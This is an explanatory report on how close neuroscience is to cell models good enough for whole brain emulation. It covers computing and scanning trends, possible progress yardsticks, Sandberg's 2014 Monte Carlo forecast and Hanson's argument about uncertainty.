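# How close neuroscience is to cell models good enough for brain emulation, and why experts disagree

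## What a brain emulation requires of its cell models

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal signalling closely enough to behave as that brain would. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, most likely after death, and build the model from the scan. Science fiction has long called this uploading. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the idea into a technical roadmap after a workshop with neuroscientists and specialists in scanning and computing. Later surveys still use their definitions. No human emulation exists. Researchers have modelled the whole brain of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, but in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the physician Maximilian Schons (2025) counts none of these models as fully accurate biologically.

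The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator lets a new computer run old programs by reproducing what the parts of the old machine did, and its author need not understand the programs. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast this with a simulation, which matches a system's outward results by any means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent an answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

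Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic (even a network of three neurons can be chaotic), so two runs of a perfect emulation would drift apart from each other and from the original brain. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

### The three requirements

The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, names three technologies that must each become good enough:

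1. Plentiful computers that are cheap, fast and able to work in parallel.
2. Scans of a particular brain, fine enough in space and in chemistry to show which cells of which type are where, and what they connect to.
3. A model of how each kind of brain cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

Someone who had all three could assemble the cell models in the pattern the scan recorded. With eyes, ears, hands and a mouth attached, the emulation should answer questions and carry out requests much as the original person would.

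A cell model is a set of rules giving a brain cell's outgoing signals and changes of state from its incoming signals and present state. Sandberg and Bostrom write the general form of these rules as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)), where x is the state, I the input and O the output. A scan of preserved tissue can supply each cell's starting state and fixed properties, but researchers have to work out f and g by experiment, largely on living cells. The essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* calls the first task scanning and the second functionalization. It compares a scan to a list of the connection strengths in an artificial neural network, which are useless to anyone who does not know what the network's units do with them.

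The rules apply to types of cell rather than individual cells, so researchers need far fewer rules than there are neurons. A human brain has something like 100 billion neurons, but Sandberg and Bostrom report estimates of at most 10,000 types, though that number is disputed. Emulation also doesn't require understanding how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson tells the journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that it is enough to know how each cell type processes signals, without knowing why that works at higher levels of organization. Sandberg and Bostrom broadly agree, but say researchers would need some understanding of brain function to tell which data matter and to check whether the model works.

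### From synapse to spike, and what happens more slowly

Most signals reach a neuron through synapses, its junctions with other neurons. An average neuron has about 10,000 of them, in the roadmap's round numbers. At a typical synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. Ions (electrically charged atoms) flow through these channels and shift the local voltage slightly, towards or away from firing. The size of the shift depends on the synapse's strength and its recent use, since many synapses briefly weaken or strengthen under repeated activity. Modellers can usually capture these short-term changes with one to three extra variables per synapse.

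The voltage changes then spread along the dendrites, the branches of a neuron that receive and combine incoming signals. They fade with distance and interact, sometimes in ways more complex than simple addition. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work in which stretches of dendrite behave like small neural networks. Many models therefore divide a neuron into compartments, each with a single voltage, instead of treating the whole cell as one point, as cruder models do. If the combined voltage near the cell body passes a threshold, more channels open in a rapid cascade and the neuron fires a spike, the brief electrical pulse that most neurons use to signal to other cells. The spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, and the process begins again at the next set of synapses.

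The timing of spikes may matter as well as their number. Some synapses grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two cells fired first, with a precision better than 5 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom saw only incomplete evidence that brains rely on exact spike times, but advised a time resolution of about a millisecond or finer to be safe.

Another difficulty is degeneracy, which means that different sets of cell properties can produce the same behaviour in a cell or circuit. Two model neurons with different mixtures of ion channels may fire identically, so a modeller need not always find the true mixture. But a model with the wrong mixture can also fit a recording and then fail under conditions that nobody recorded. The parameters also still need fairly precise values, because the fitting experiments reviewed by Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that the workable mixtures lie in narrow,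 separate regions.

The processes described so far happen within milliseconds. A cell's responses also change over seconds, hours and months, and a model that omits these slower changes could pass a short test and still be wrong.

Plasticity is lasting change in a cell or synapse caused by its activity, and neuroscientists think it underlies learning. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation without it would resemble a confused patient who cannot form new long-term memories. About 200 kinds of molecule are involved in plasticity at the synapse, though many may serve the same few basic functions in parallel. Dendrites also grow and lose branch tips over months.

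Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, are chemicals that change how large groups of neurons respond, often over a wide area and for seconds or longer. They can shift a whole network from one firing pattern to another even though the connections between neurons stay in place. More than 200 were known in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that an emulation would probably need to include all of their interactions, because they affect mood, learning, perception and consciousness.

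Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, pass waves of calcium among themselves and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons, though biologists long thought they only supported neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom rated it only "possible" that an emulation would need to model glia, but "very likely" that it would need to model short-term synaptic change and neuromodulators not yet discovered. If glia process information in fine detail, modeling them would raise the memory requirement at least tenfold. The computing requirement would grow less, because glial signals take seconds. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed glia among the features whose importance is poorly understood.

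### Levels of detail

A model's level of detail is the finest structure it represents, from whole cells through branches of cells to molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels from one John Fiala presented at their workshop, and estimated the computing resources that most levels would require to emulate a human brain in real time. Processing is measured in arithmetic operations per second.

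| Level | Finest thing represented | Memory (terabytes) | Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Abstract information processing | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions and the links between them | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
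| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each compartment | 10,000 | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell these complexes lie | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ |
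| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | no estimate | no estimate |

These figures are rough, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call them "quite debatable". An appendix to the roadmap gives about 10¹⁸ operations for a model much like level 5. The level 4 figure has held up better. Schons gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a typical digital neuron with its synapses, or 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for 100 billion neurons.

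Moving from level 4 to level 5 hardly changes the memory required but multiplies the processing by ten thousand. The cell model determines how fast the computer must be, because if a neuron needs a thousand compartments with working ion channels, the computer has to update all of them thousands of times a second.

The choice of cell model also determines what the scan must record. A level 4 model needs a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a scan resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. For a level 5 model, the scan must also show which ion channels and receptors each cell has, or enough to infer them. Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopes, which show shape very well but almost nothing of chemistry. For instance, "silent" synapses lack one type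 of receptor and do not pass on ordinary signals, but according to Sandberg and Bostrom, they look the same as working synapses in electron micrographs. A model that depends on such differences needs another kind of scan, because sharper images of shape would not reveal them.

The physics of molecules is far better understood than the function of a brain region, so at level 10 a modeller could in principle do without cell models and calculate from physics alone. That would take 10⁴³ operations per second and a record of every molecule. Cell models avoid these requirements, but they work only if the fine detail can be summarized without harming the emulation.

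Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Engineers can predict the logic of a computer chip without tracking its electrons, since small electrical variations do not alter the ones and zeros. Turbulent water cannot be simplified in this way. If brains were like turbulence at every practical scale, emulation would be infeasible. The roadmap assumes they are not, and leaves the level at which the separation occurs to be determined by experiment. In an informal poll, most workshop participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two hoped a coarser level would be enough, and two suspected early emulations would need parts of levels 8 or 9.

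### What "well enough" means

Zanichelli and colleagues separate the question of how detailed a model must be from the question of how accurate it must be. Their "minimal brain emulation" is a checklist of features: an accurate connectome, neurons with compartments, diverse cell types, full plasticity and interacting neuromodulators. A model could have all of these and still make poor predictions about the animal. Accuracy therefore needs its own standard, and people who ask whether cell models work "well enough" have at least three different standards in mind.

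One test of a cell model is whether it matches a single cell's spikes. An experimenter feeds the same input to a real neuron and to its model, then compares when each fires. Laboratories can already do this and score the result. But a brief test need not involve plasticity or neuromodulators, and if the input is a current injected at the cell body, it largely bypasses the dendrites.

This report uses a different standard. A "sufficient cell model" is one accurate enough that a brain built from such models would behave like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom divide this goal into stages. A modestly successful emulation would produce recognizable brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness, while a more successful one would show the full range of behaviour and learning normal for the species.

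A cell model that passes the spike test may not pass the behavioural test, and vice versa. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that a "good enough" model of each unit should yield the same general behaviour even if it misses details, so a sufficient cell model might predict exact spike times poorly. Conversely, a model that predicts spikes well might still produce the wrong behaviour, because a small error in the model of one cell type would recur in every cell of that type, and errors in the same direction do not cancel. Hanson expected most emulations that were nearly right to go badly wrong. He thought that one with faulty hormonal regulation of emotion, for example, would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

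The most demanding standard is preserving a person's memories and character. An emulation might be awake, fluent and sane without meeting it. Sandberg and Bostrom require what they call an individual emulation to retain most of the original's memories and skills. They propose testing this by training an animal, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation still responds as trained. Their standard allows some loss. The scan would lose thoughts held only in ongoing activity, but people revived from near-drowning in cold water are still themselves after their brain activity has stopped for a time. Much depends on the scan, since even flawless cell models with the wrong synaptic strengths would produce a healthy brain without the person's memories. The cell models matter as well, because a faulty rule for plasticity could erode old memories as the emulation ran. Schons calls the accuracy needed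 to preserve identity "absolutely unclear".

Experts disagree about how far neuroscience is from sufficient cell models, and much of the disagreement is about what would count as evidence. Some, including Hanson, hold that a cell's signalling is simple enough for fairly modest models to capture, so good work on one cell type after another should be enough. Others doubt that anyone can yet say which parts of the chemistry, plasticity or glia a model can safely leave out, and they regard success with single cells in a dish as weak evidence about a whole brain. A more radical objection is that the distance can't be measured, unlike computer speed or scanner resolution, because there is no agreed score at which a cell model is sufficient, and only a working emulation would prove that it was. Others reply that researchers can learn a good deal before then from partial tests on single cells and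 on the nervous systems of small animals.

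## Trends in computing and scanning, and the missing trend for cell models

Progress in a technology is easiest to extrapolate when it has a unit of measurement, a long series of past values and a known target. DNA sequencing had all three. Laboratories could state the price of reading a million letters of DNA, they had years of falling prices to plot, and they knew that a human genome has about three billion letters. Anyone could extend the trend to make a reasoned estimate of when sequencing a genome would cost a thousand dollars.

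Plotting a technology's progress requires a unit of measurement. The resulting trend shows how fast the technology is improving, but judging how far it still has to go also requires a target. Among the requirements for brain emulation, computing comes closest to having both. Scanning has several units and some history, but its records are patchy. Cell models have no agreed unit and no known target.

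The table below compares past and recent figures for computing and scanning with what emulating a human brain would need. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. The computing needs are Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for level 4 (single spiking neurons) and level 5 (neurons with compartments and ion channels).

| Measure | Earlier | Recent | Human brain |
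|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a leading supercomputer (operations per second) | 4.1 × 10¹³ (2004) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ (2024) | 10¹⁸ at level 4, 10²² at level 5 |
| Memory of the same machines (terabytes) | 10 | 5,400 | 8,000 at level 4, 10,000 at level 5 |
| Mammalian brain tissue mapped at the level of synapses | 0.0000015 mm³ (2015) | about 1 mm³ | about 1,200,000 mm³ |
| Cost per reconstructed neuron | $16,500 (worm, 1986) | $100 (larval fish), $1,000 for proofreading alone (rodent) | $0.01, for a total near $1 billion |

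### Computing

The recent supercomputer in the table is El Capitan in California, and the earlier one is Japan's Earth Simulator. A machine of El Capitan's class costs about $600 million, so each dollar buys roughly 3 billion operations per second. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak hardware speed has tripled about every two years over the past two decades.

On paper, El Capitan is already fast enough for level 4, but level 5 would require a machine nearly 6,000 times faster. If machines at the same price kept tripling in speed every two years, they would reach level 5 in about 16 years. Level 7, which tracks protein concentrations and gene activity, would take about 33 years on the same assumption. So even if the trend held steady, the date would depend heavily on how detailed the cell models have to be.

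These calculations overstate what the hardware can do, because they count only arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, has grown only 1.6-fold every two years, and the capacity of the links between chips only 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, growth compounds to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic speed, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for the links. El Capitan has only about two-thirds of the memory that level 4 requires.

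In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, the graphics chips that are now standard hardware for AI. The simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes the delay mainly to chips waiting for messages from other chips. He estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest neurons would need about 20,000 current GPUs and that this waiting would still slow it down.

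Most simulations update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not anything has happened there. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the arithmetic by a few powers of ten, though the reduction is smaller in densely connected, highly active networks.

### Scanning

Scanning a brain takes several steps, each measured in its own unit. Researchers slice the tissue and image it, and software traces each neuron through thousands of images. People then proofread the tracing, correcting places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. Proofreading has been the most expensive step. It takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron, but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

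In 2015 Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, wrote in the *New York Times* that "no one has any realistic estimate" of how long even a brain-sized connectome would take, though he accepted that progress was swift. His own "wild guess" was centuries. The best map of mammalian brain tissue at the time covered 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times that number. Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) quotes his article at length.

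Ten years later, researchers had imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is about 300,000 times as many synapses as in the map Miller described, though the two are not strictly comparable. Software detected the synapses, and people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons. The first release of a similar volume of human cortex included 104 proofread cells out of roughly 16,000.

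There are now costed estimates for a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Schons recalls that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the imaging at $200–300 million and the proofreading at $7–21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Three years later he thinks that about five years and $100 million might be enough, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He gives three reasons for the change:

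- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a polymer, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses.
- Protein "barcodes", developed by the research organisation E11 Bio, give each neuron its own combination of colours, which makes it easier to trace.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape and rejects many of the errors that people used to fix.

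PATHFINDER reportedly raises proofreading throughput 84-fold, which would cut 40 hours of proofreading to about half an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the result comes from a preprint and still has to hold up on other datasets.

A human connectome requires a much longer extrapolation. From 1986 to the recent fish projects, the cost per neuron halved about every five years. At that pace, falling from $1,000 to one cent per neuron would take around 86 years. But the reported gain from PATHFINDER, if it applied to the whole cost, would provide six of the seventeen halvings needed in one step. Extrapolating from past costs would not have predicted that gain. The trend is also rough, because it joins worms to fish and then to rodents, whose neurons are harder to trace.

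Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years, while imaging a human brain would take about 30,000 microscopes a decade. The human brain images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression could shrink the images more than a hundredfold.

Miller's objection has therefore lost some, but not all, of its force. The two mouse estimates, made only three years apart, differ about a hundredfold in cost. Schons gets his figure of about $100 billion for the first human connectome by multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by a thousand, but nobody has yet completed a mouse connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a precise historical trendline for reconstruction methods is not yet feasible, because published results differ in data quality, computing power and what the researchers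 were trying to trace. They want laboratories to report standard figures, such as errors and hours of labour per cubic micrometre. Researchers could establish a proper trend for scanning fairly soon if they agreed to keep these records.

The table's target is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that a map of shapes and connections is enough. Expansion methods can currently show about 20 proteins in the same tissue. Schons mentions that modellers might need hundreds of molecular labels to predict a neuron's activity. If so, scanning would have much further to go, and researchers could find this out only by learning more about the cell models.

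### Possible yardsticks for cell models

Miller also doubted that a connectome would be enough. He wrote that it might give an average strength for each connection but would miss short-term changes and plasticity, whose details differ from synapse to synapse. According to current theories of memory, a synapse must keep adjusting how easily it changes. Otherwise old memories would quickly disappear, or new ones would hardly form.

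The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Miller had ignored the pace of technology, and that what matters is the ratio between complexity and progress. That ratio is reasonable to ask for, but while researchers can put numbers on both complexity and progress for counting synapses, they can do so for neither when it comes to learning what synapses do. The blogger who posted Miller's text on Freethought Blogs made a similar point about Marcus's own example, the genome. Laboratories can read its letters quickly and cheaply, but reading more of them will not explain how they give rise to a cell.

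The Brain Preservation Foundation, which assesses methods of preserving brains after death, replied to Miller in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. It argued that emulation relies on computing and other information technologies, which have improved exponentially. But it conceded that the detail needed to emulate a neuron is "an ongoing question". The exponential trend therefore applies to the machines that would run the cell models, but not to the knowledge needed to build them. The Foundation also expected validated models of long-term memory storage within a decade, starting with simple animals. Ten years later, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the field was still largely unable to understand plasticity by tracking changes in the structure of neurons.

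Progress on cell models might be measured in several ways. The simplest is to count the cell types that researchers have characterised, with Sandberg and Bostrom's disputed maximum of 10,000 as the target. But the total depends on how finely biologists divide the types. It's also unclear what should count as characterised, since a laboratory can record a cell's shape and active genes without learning how it responds to signals.

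The roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates the problem. Biologists have identified all 302 of its neurons and mapped their connections, so a catalogue of its neurons would be 100% complete. The Foundation's president explains in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article* that the worm is still hard to simulate because researchers know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse function. A count also gives every type equal weight. A catalogue of 9,999 types out of 10,000 would be 99.99% complete even if the missing type were a brainstem neuron whose chemicals help determine whether a person is awake or asleep.

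How well a model predicts activity is closer to what an emulator needs to know. In ZAPBench, a public test based on larval zebrafish, modellers receive 10 seconds of recorded activity from over 70,000 neurons and forecast the next 30 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues hope such tests will do for emulation what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did for AI, which was to let researchers measure progress without settling what intelligence is.

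Scores on such a test could rise without cell models improving. ZAPBench uses one sample per second, which is far too slow to show single spikes. A model can also predict activity well without containing any cell models. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, without a map of the neurons' connections, and it predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. No one knows what score would be enough, because small errors can build up as a model runs. A model might do well over 30 seconds but drift into impossible activity within an hour.

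Modellers could instead count parameters, the adjustable numbers in a cell model's equations, and track the share they have measured. Schons estimates that a fairly simple neuron model has 100 to 10,000 parameters and that a detailed one often has millions. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a model of a mouse brain would have roughly as many parameters as the largest AI models of late 2025, and a model of a human brain would have about a thousand times more. But the total depends on the level of detail. If a laboratory had measured all 1,000 parameters of a model and then discovered that the cell needed a million, its measured share would fall from 100% to 0.1%.

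The share of parameters measured can also overstate how much work remains. Because of degeneracy, a model may work without the true value of every parameter. Researchers may also be able to infer some values from a scan. For instance, Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. If many such rules exist, modellers could skip most of the measurements.

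The amount of recorded brain activity comes closer to having a proper trend. Schons considers the shortage of data for setting parameters the central challenge of emulation, ahead of computing. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 values per second. Optical methods now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million values per second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would yield 14 billion values per second in a mouse and 17 trillion in a human.

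This gives a unit of measurement, 40 years of data and an apparent target, but nobody has shown how recording a whole brain relates to having sufficient cell models. Neurons of the same type share their rules, so a modest sample might be enough. But many different sets of parameters can fit the same passive recording, so Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and observe the effects. A few hours of such experiments might teach modellers more than a thousand hours of passive recording. One analysis they cite estimates how much more data is needed, but only for the worm and only for models with few biological assumptions. It suggests that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist.

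The number of neurons in a simulation is the least useful measure. The Fudan simulation already has as many neurons as a human brain, but its builders had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

Zanichelli and colleagues rate existing brain models from 0 to 3 on each of ten dimensions, without combining the ratings into a single score. No model does well on all ten. The ratings are useful for seeing what modellers have left out. Adding them up would not measure how far a model is from being good enough for emulation, because nobody knows how a point for plasticity compares with a point for neuromodulation, or what total would be sufficient. Some people argue that only a working emulation could settle that.

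### Sandberg's 2014 model

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, tried to estimate a date for the first human emulation despite these gaps. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) sets four conditions for it. Three match Hanson's requirements: fast enough computers, a scan of a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The fourth is that some project can afford the necessary computing.

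A Monte Carlo model draws random values for its uncertain inputs, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. Sandberg's model has six such inputs.

| Input | What the model draws | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | A level near detailed electrophysiology, give or take about one level | Consensus of the roadmap workshop |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely | Assumption |
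| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve through a random resample of past data | Historical data |
| Start of serious work on brain-scale scanning | A date within 30 years | Assumption |
| Time to develop scanning | Normal distribution with mean 10 years and standard deviation 10 years, with negative values made positive | Comparison with the human genome effort |
| Time to learn to interpret scans | A broader distribution with standard deviation 30 years, counted from the same start date | Sandberg's judgement |

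For each simulated future, the program converts the level of detail into a required number of operations per second. It multiplies the computing curve by the budget to find the year in which the project could afford that many operations. It also adds the development times for scanning and neuroscience to the start date to find the year each would be ready. The emulation date is the latest of the three years. Sandberg simulated 100,000 futures.

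The best-known result, 2064, is the median arrival date among only those futures in which emulation arrives at all. A quarter of those arrivals come before 2053 and three-quarters before 2080. Summaries often leave out that condition. An AI-generated abstract of Sandberg's paper in an online bibliography mentions only "a significant chance" of arrival before 2064, and elsewhere the result appears as an unconditional 50% chance by that year.

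In 20% of the simulated futures, computers never become good enough for emulation. Emulation exists by 2064 in half of the other 80%, or about 40% of all the futures. The overall chance passes 50% between 2064 and 2080. Sandberg warns against taking the 20% seriously as an estimate of failure. The model assumes that brains are computable and that a scan can capture what matters, and he thinks nobody can estimate how likely those assumptions are to be true.

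He reran the model with an older set of computing data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a plain exponential curve.

| Version | Median, if emulation arrives | Middle half of arrivals | Computers never good enough | Neuroscience arrives last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 35% |
| Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 51% |
| Exponential curve | 2115 | 2101–2129 | does not occur | seldom, as computing is usually last |

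The version with the Nordhaus data has the earliest median, 2059, yet emulation arrives in fewer than half of its futures. Quoting only the median would make this more pessimistic version look more optimistic. Neuroscience is also the last condition to be met in 51% of cases, up from 35%, although Sandberg changed none of the assumptions about neuroscience. These percentages depend on the assumed timing of every condition, so they're weak evidence about which problem is hardest.

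Only the computing curve comes from historical data, and even that is very uncertain. In the main version, the middle 90% of the curves spans 37 powers of ten in 2100. The neuroscience input is not based on data, and Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate because it depends on funding, luck, skill, and how well the chosen methods suit the unknown facts. He doubts that looking at how long similar projects took would help. Researchers would have to know a good deal about the problem before they could tell which projects were similar, so "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". He describes the model's inputs in general as his own guesses.

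The model also draws the time needed for neuroscience independently of the level of detail required. If the brain needs protein-level models, the simulated wait for computers gets longer, but the time needed to learn the rules does not. In practice, finer models would presumably take longer to work out.

Events since 2014 allow a rough check on the scanning input. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. Compared with that schedule, an average of ten years from a serious start to scanning a whole human brain looks short. The neuroscience input cannot be checked in a similar way because there is no data series to compare it with.

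If computing is the last condition to be met, Sandberg expects plenty of warning, because emulations of small animals would already work and people could watch the cost of emulating larger ones fall. If neuroscience is last, he thinks success could come suddenly, after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress. By then, computers might be so cheap that the first project could run a great many emulations at once.

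### Hidden bottlenecks and the latest date

Sandberg's neuroscience input is a single number, but it covers software for reading images, experiments on living cells and methods of checking the result. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that most forecasts of emulation have this kind of weakness. Emulation depends on a network of technologies, many with prerequisites of their own, and forecasters usually consider only a fraction of it. A slow technology in the part they ignore could be a bottleneck that holds up everything else. Alstott recommends finding bottlenecks early by describing the network in detail.

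A forecaster in 2008 could have plotted the speed of microscopes and overlooked proofreading, the step that would make up most of the cost of a mouse connectome. Similarly, a chart of operations per second doesn't show the links between chips.

Alstott also finds that even noisy forecasts can reveal a bottleneck. If one technology seems likely to arrive 40 years after all the others, an error of ten years in each forecast would not change which one comes last. This is encouraging for proofreading and memory, where rough forecasts are possible. It helps less with cell models, because without a unit or a target, a forecaster may not have even a noisy estimate.

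The arithmetic of a latest date shows how much that matters. An emulation has to wait for its slowest component, so its date T is

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_models).

If the three dates are independent, the chance that an emulation is possible by a given year is the product of the three chances. The following numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Suppose that by 2060 computing is ready with probability 0.9 and scanning with probability 0.8. If the probability that cell models are sufficient by then is 0.2, the chance of emulation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 14%. If that probability is 0.8, the chance of emulation is about 58%.

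Better forecasts of computing and scanning would do little to narrow that range. Even if both were certain to be ready by 2060, the low case would rise only from 14% to 20%. A forecaster who knew nothing about the cell models could only place the probability between 0 and 72%.

The three dates are probably not independent. Better scans would help neuroscientists build cell models, and a simple cell model would need less computing and a less detailed scan. But however the dates depend on each other, the chance that computing, scanning and cell models are all ready can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, and it can't be lower than 1 minus the sum of the three chances of failure. It must therefore lie between 0 and 20% with a model probability of 0.2, and between 50% and 80% with 0.8, so the two ranges can't overlap.

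Because the probabilities are multiplied, overlooking a prerequisite can also greatly inflate the estimate. If each of the three components has an even chance of being ready by 2060, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is only 12.5%. The same applies within a component. Suppose the 0.8 for cell models covers only the rules for spiking, and that the rules for plasticity, neuromodulators and glia are also needed, each with an independent chance of 0.8. The probability for cell models as a whole is then about 0.41, and the chance of an emulation by 2060 falls from 58% to 29%.

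## The argument that nobody can tell how close the models are until one works

Robin Hanson has argued that researchers can't know how close their cell models are to being good enough until they have models that are. If he is right, decades of work on cell models could leave forecasters hardly better informed until an emulation runs.

### Early statements

Hanson made this argument most plainly in a podcast interview, Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, soon after his book *The Age of Em* came out in 2016. He said that neuroscientists had decent models of a few cell types, which they had compared with real cells in the laboratory, but that nobody knew how many types there were. Until the models are good enough, he said, "you just don't really know how far away you are". Yet in the same interview he said that computing, scanning and cell models were all on course to be ready within roughly a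 century. The book's cover also gives about a hundred years. In a talk on the book, he said that the wait depends on how deep into the brain's structure modellers have to go, but would be about a century even in the worst case.

An older version of this argument appears in *Brains more complicated than previously thought*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. It opens with the finding that axons can signal to one another and that some respond to what happened to the cell over the previous minute or so (also reported in TYWKIWDBI's *New insights into how neurons work*, February 2011). The original poster asked how much detail an upload could safely leave out. One participant replied that the only way to be sure a method is sufficient to build a brain is to use it and get a brain. The participant added that the same was true of flying machines, since nobody could be sure a design would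 fly before trying it.

That comment is about whether anyone can be certain a model will work, while Hanson's is about whether anyone can tell how close the models are. An engineer can be unsure whether a design will fly and still know a good deal about how close it is. The Wright brothers measured the lift of small model wings in a wind tunnel and flew gliders before they built a powered aeroplane. Hanson's claim is more interesting because it implies that neuroscience has no comparable way to test cell models along the way.

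The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung came close to the same argument in his 2012 book *Connectome*, in a passage that Scientific American published as *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. He criticised the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort led by Henry Markram to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, for lacking a clear criterion of success. Seung expected that observers could one day try to tell a simulation from the real brain, as judges in Alan Turing's test try to tell a computer from a person. Such a test would show when the modellers had succeeded. Until then, he wrote, "we need a way of knowing if we're going in the right direction". Seung saw the missing criterion as a flaw in the research, whereas Hanson thinks it is inherent in modelling.

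### The premises

Spelled out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Nobody has a complete list of the features that a sufficient cell model must include.
2. An emulation that lacks just one of these features may fail as a whole.
3. Only a complete test, on a whole brain and across its full range of behaviour, shows whether a feature is missing.

If all three hold, neither a failed emulation nor an encouraging laboratory result tells anyone how many features are still missing.

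The first premise has good support. Schons notes that there is no official list of the components an emulation must model. A single item on any such list can also include many others. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes an international project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm makes more than 250 neuropeptides, small proteins that carry signals between cells, and biologists know little about what most of them do. In one type of worm neuron, separate parts of the cell carry calcium signals that encode the movement of the head. A model of that neuron must therefore represent those parts separately, and nobody knows how many other neurons must be modeled this way.

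The second premise is less secure. Hanson's early essay supports it, since he expected most nearly correct emulations to go badly wrong. The economist James Miller is more hopeful in *Singularity Rising*. He expects brains to tolerate an emulation's small errors because people usually go on thinking much as before after an infection, a blow to the head or a change of temperature. But he concedes that copying a brain into a computer might introduce changes that evolution never had a chance to guard against. This concession weakens his case considerably, because a faulty emulation might make every cell of some type follow a wrong rule, whereas the neurons that survive a blow to the head still follow the right ones.

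The third premise is plausible for slow processes such as plasticity, which a short test can miss. It is hard to accept for every feature, because some omissions would presumably show up in a single cell or a small circuit.

If these premises are taken strictly, only a working emulation counts as evidence of how close the models are. On a looser reading, partial results also count, but they leave a wide range of possible answers.

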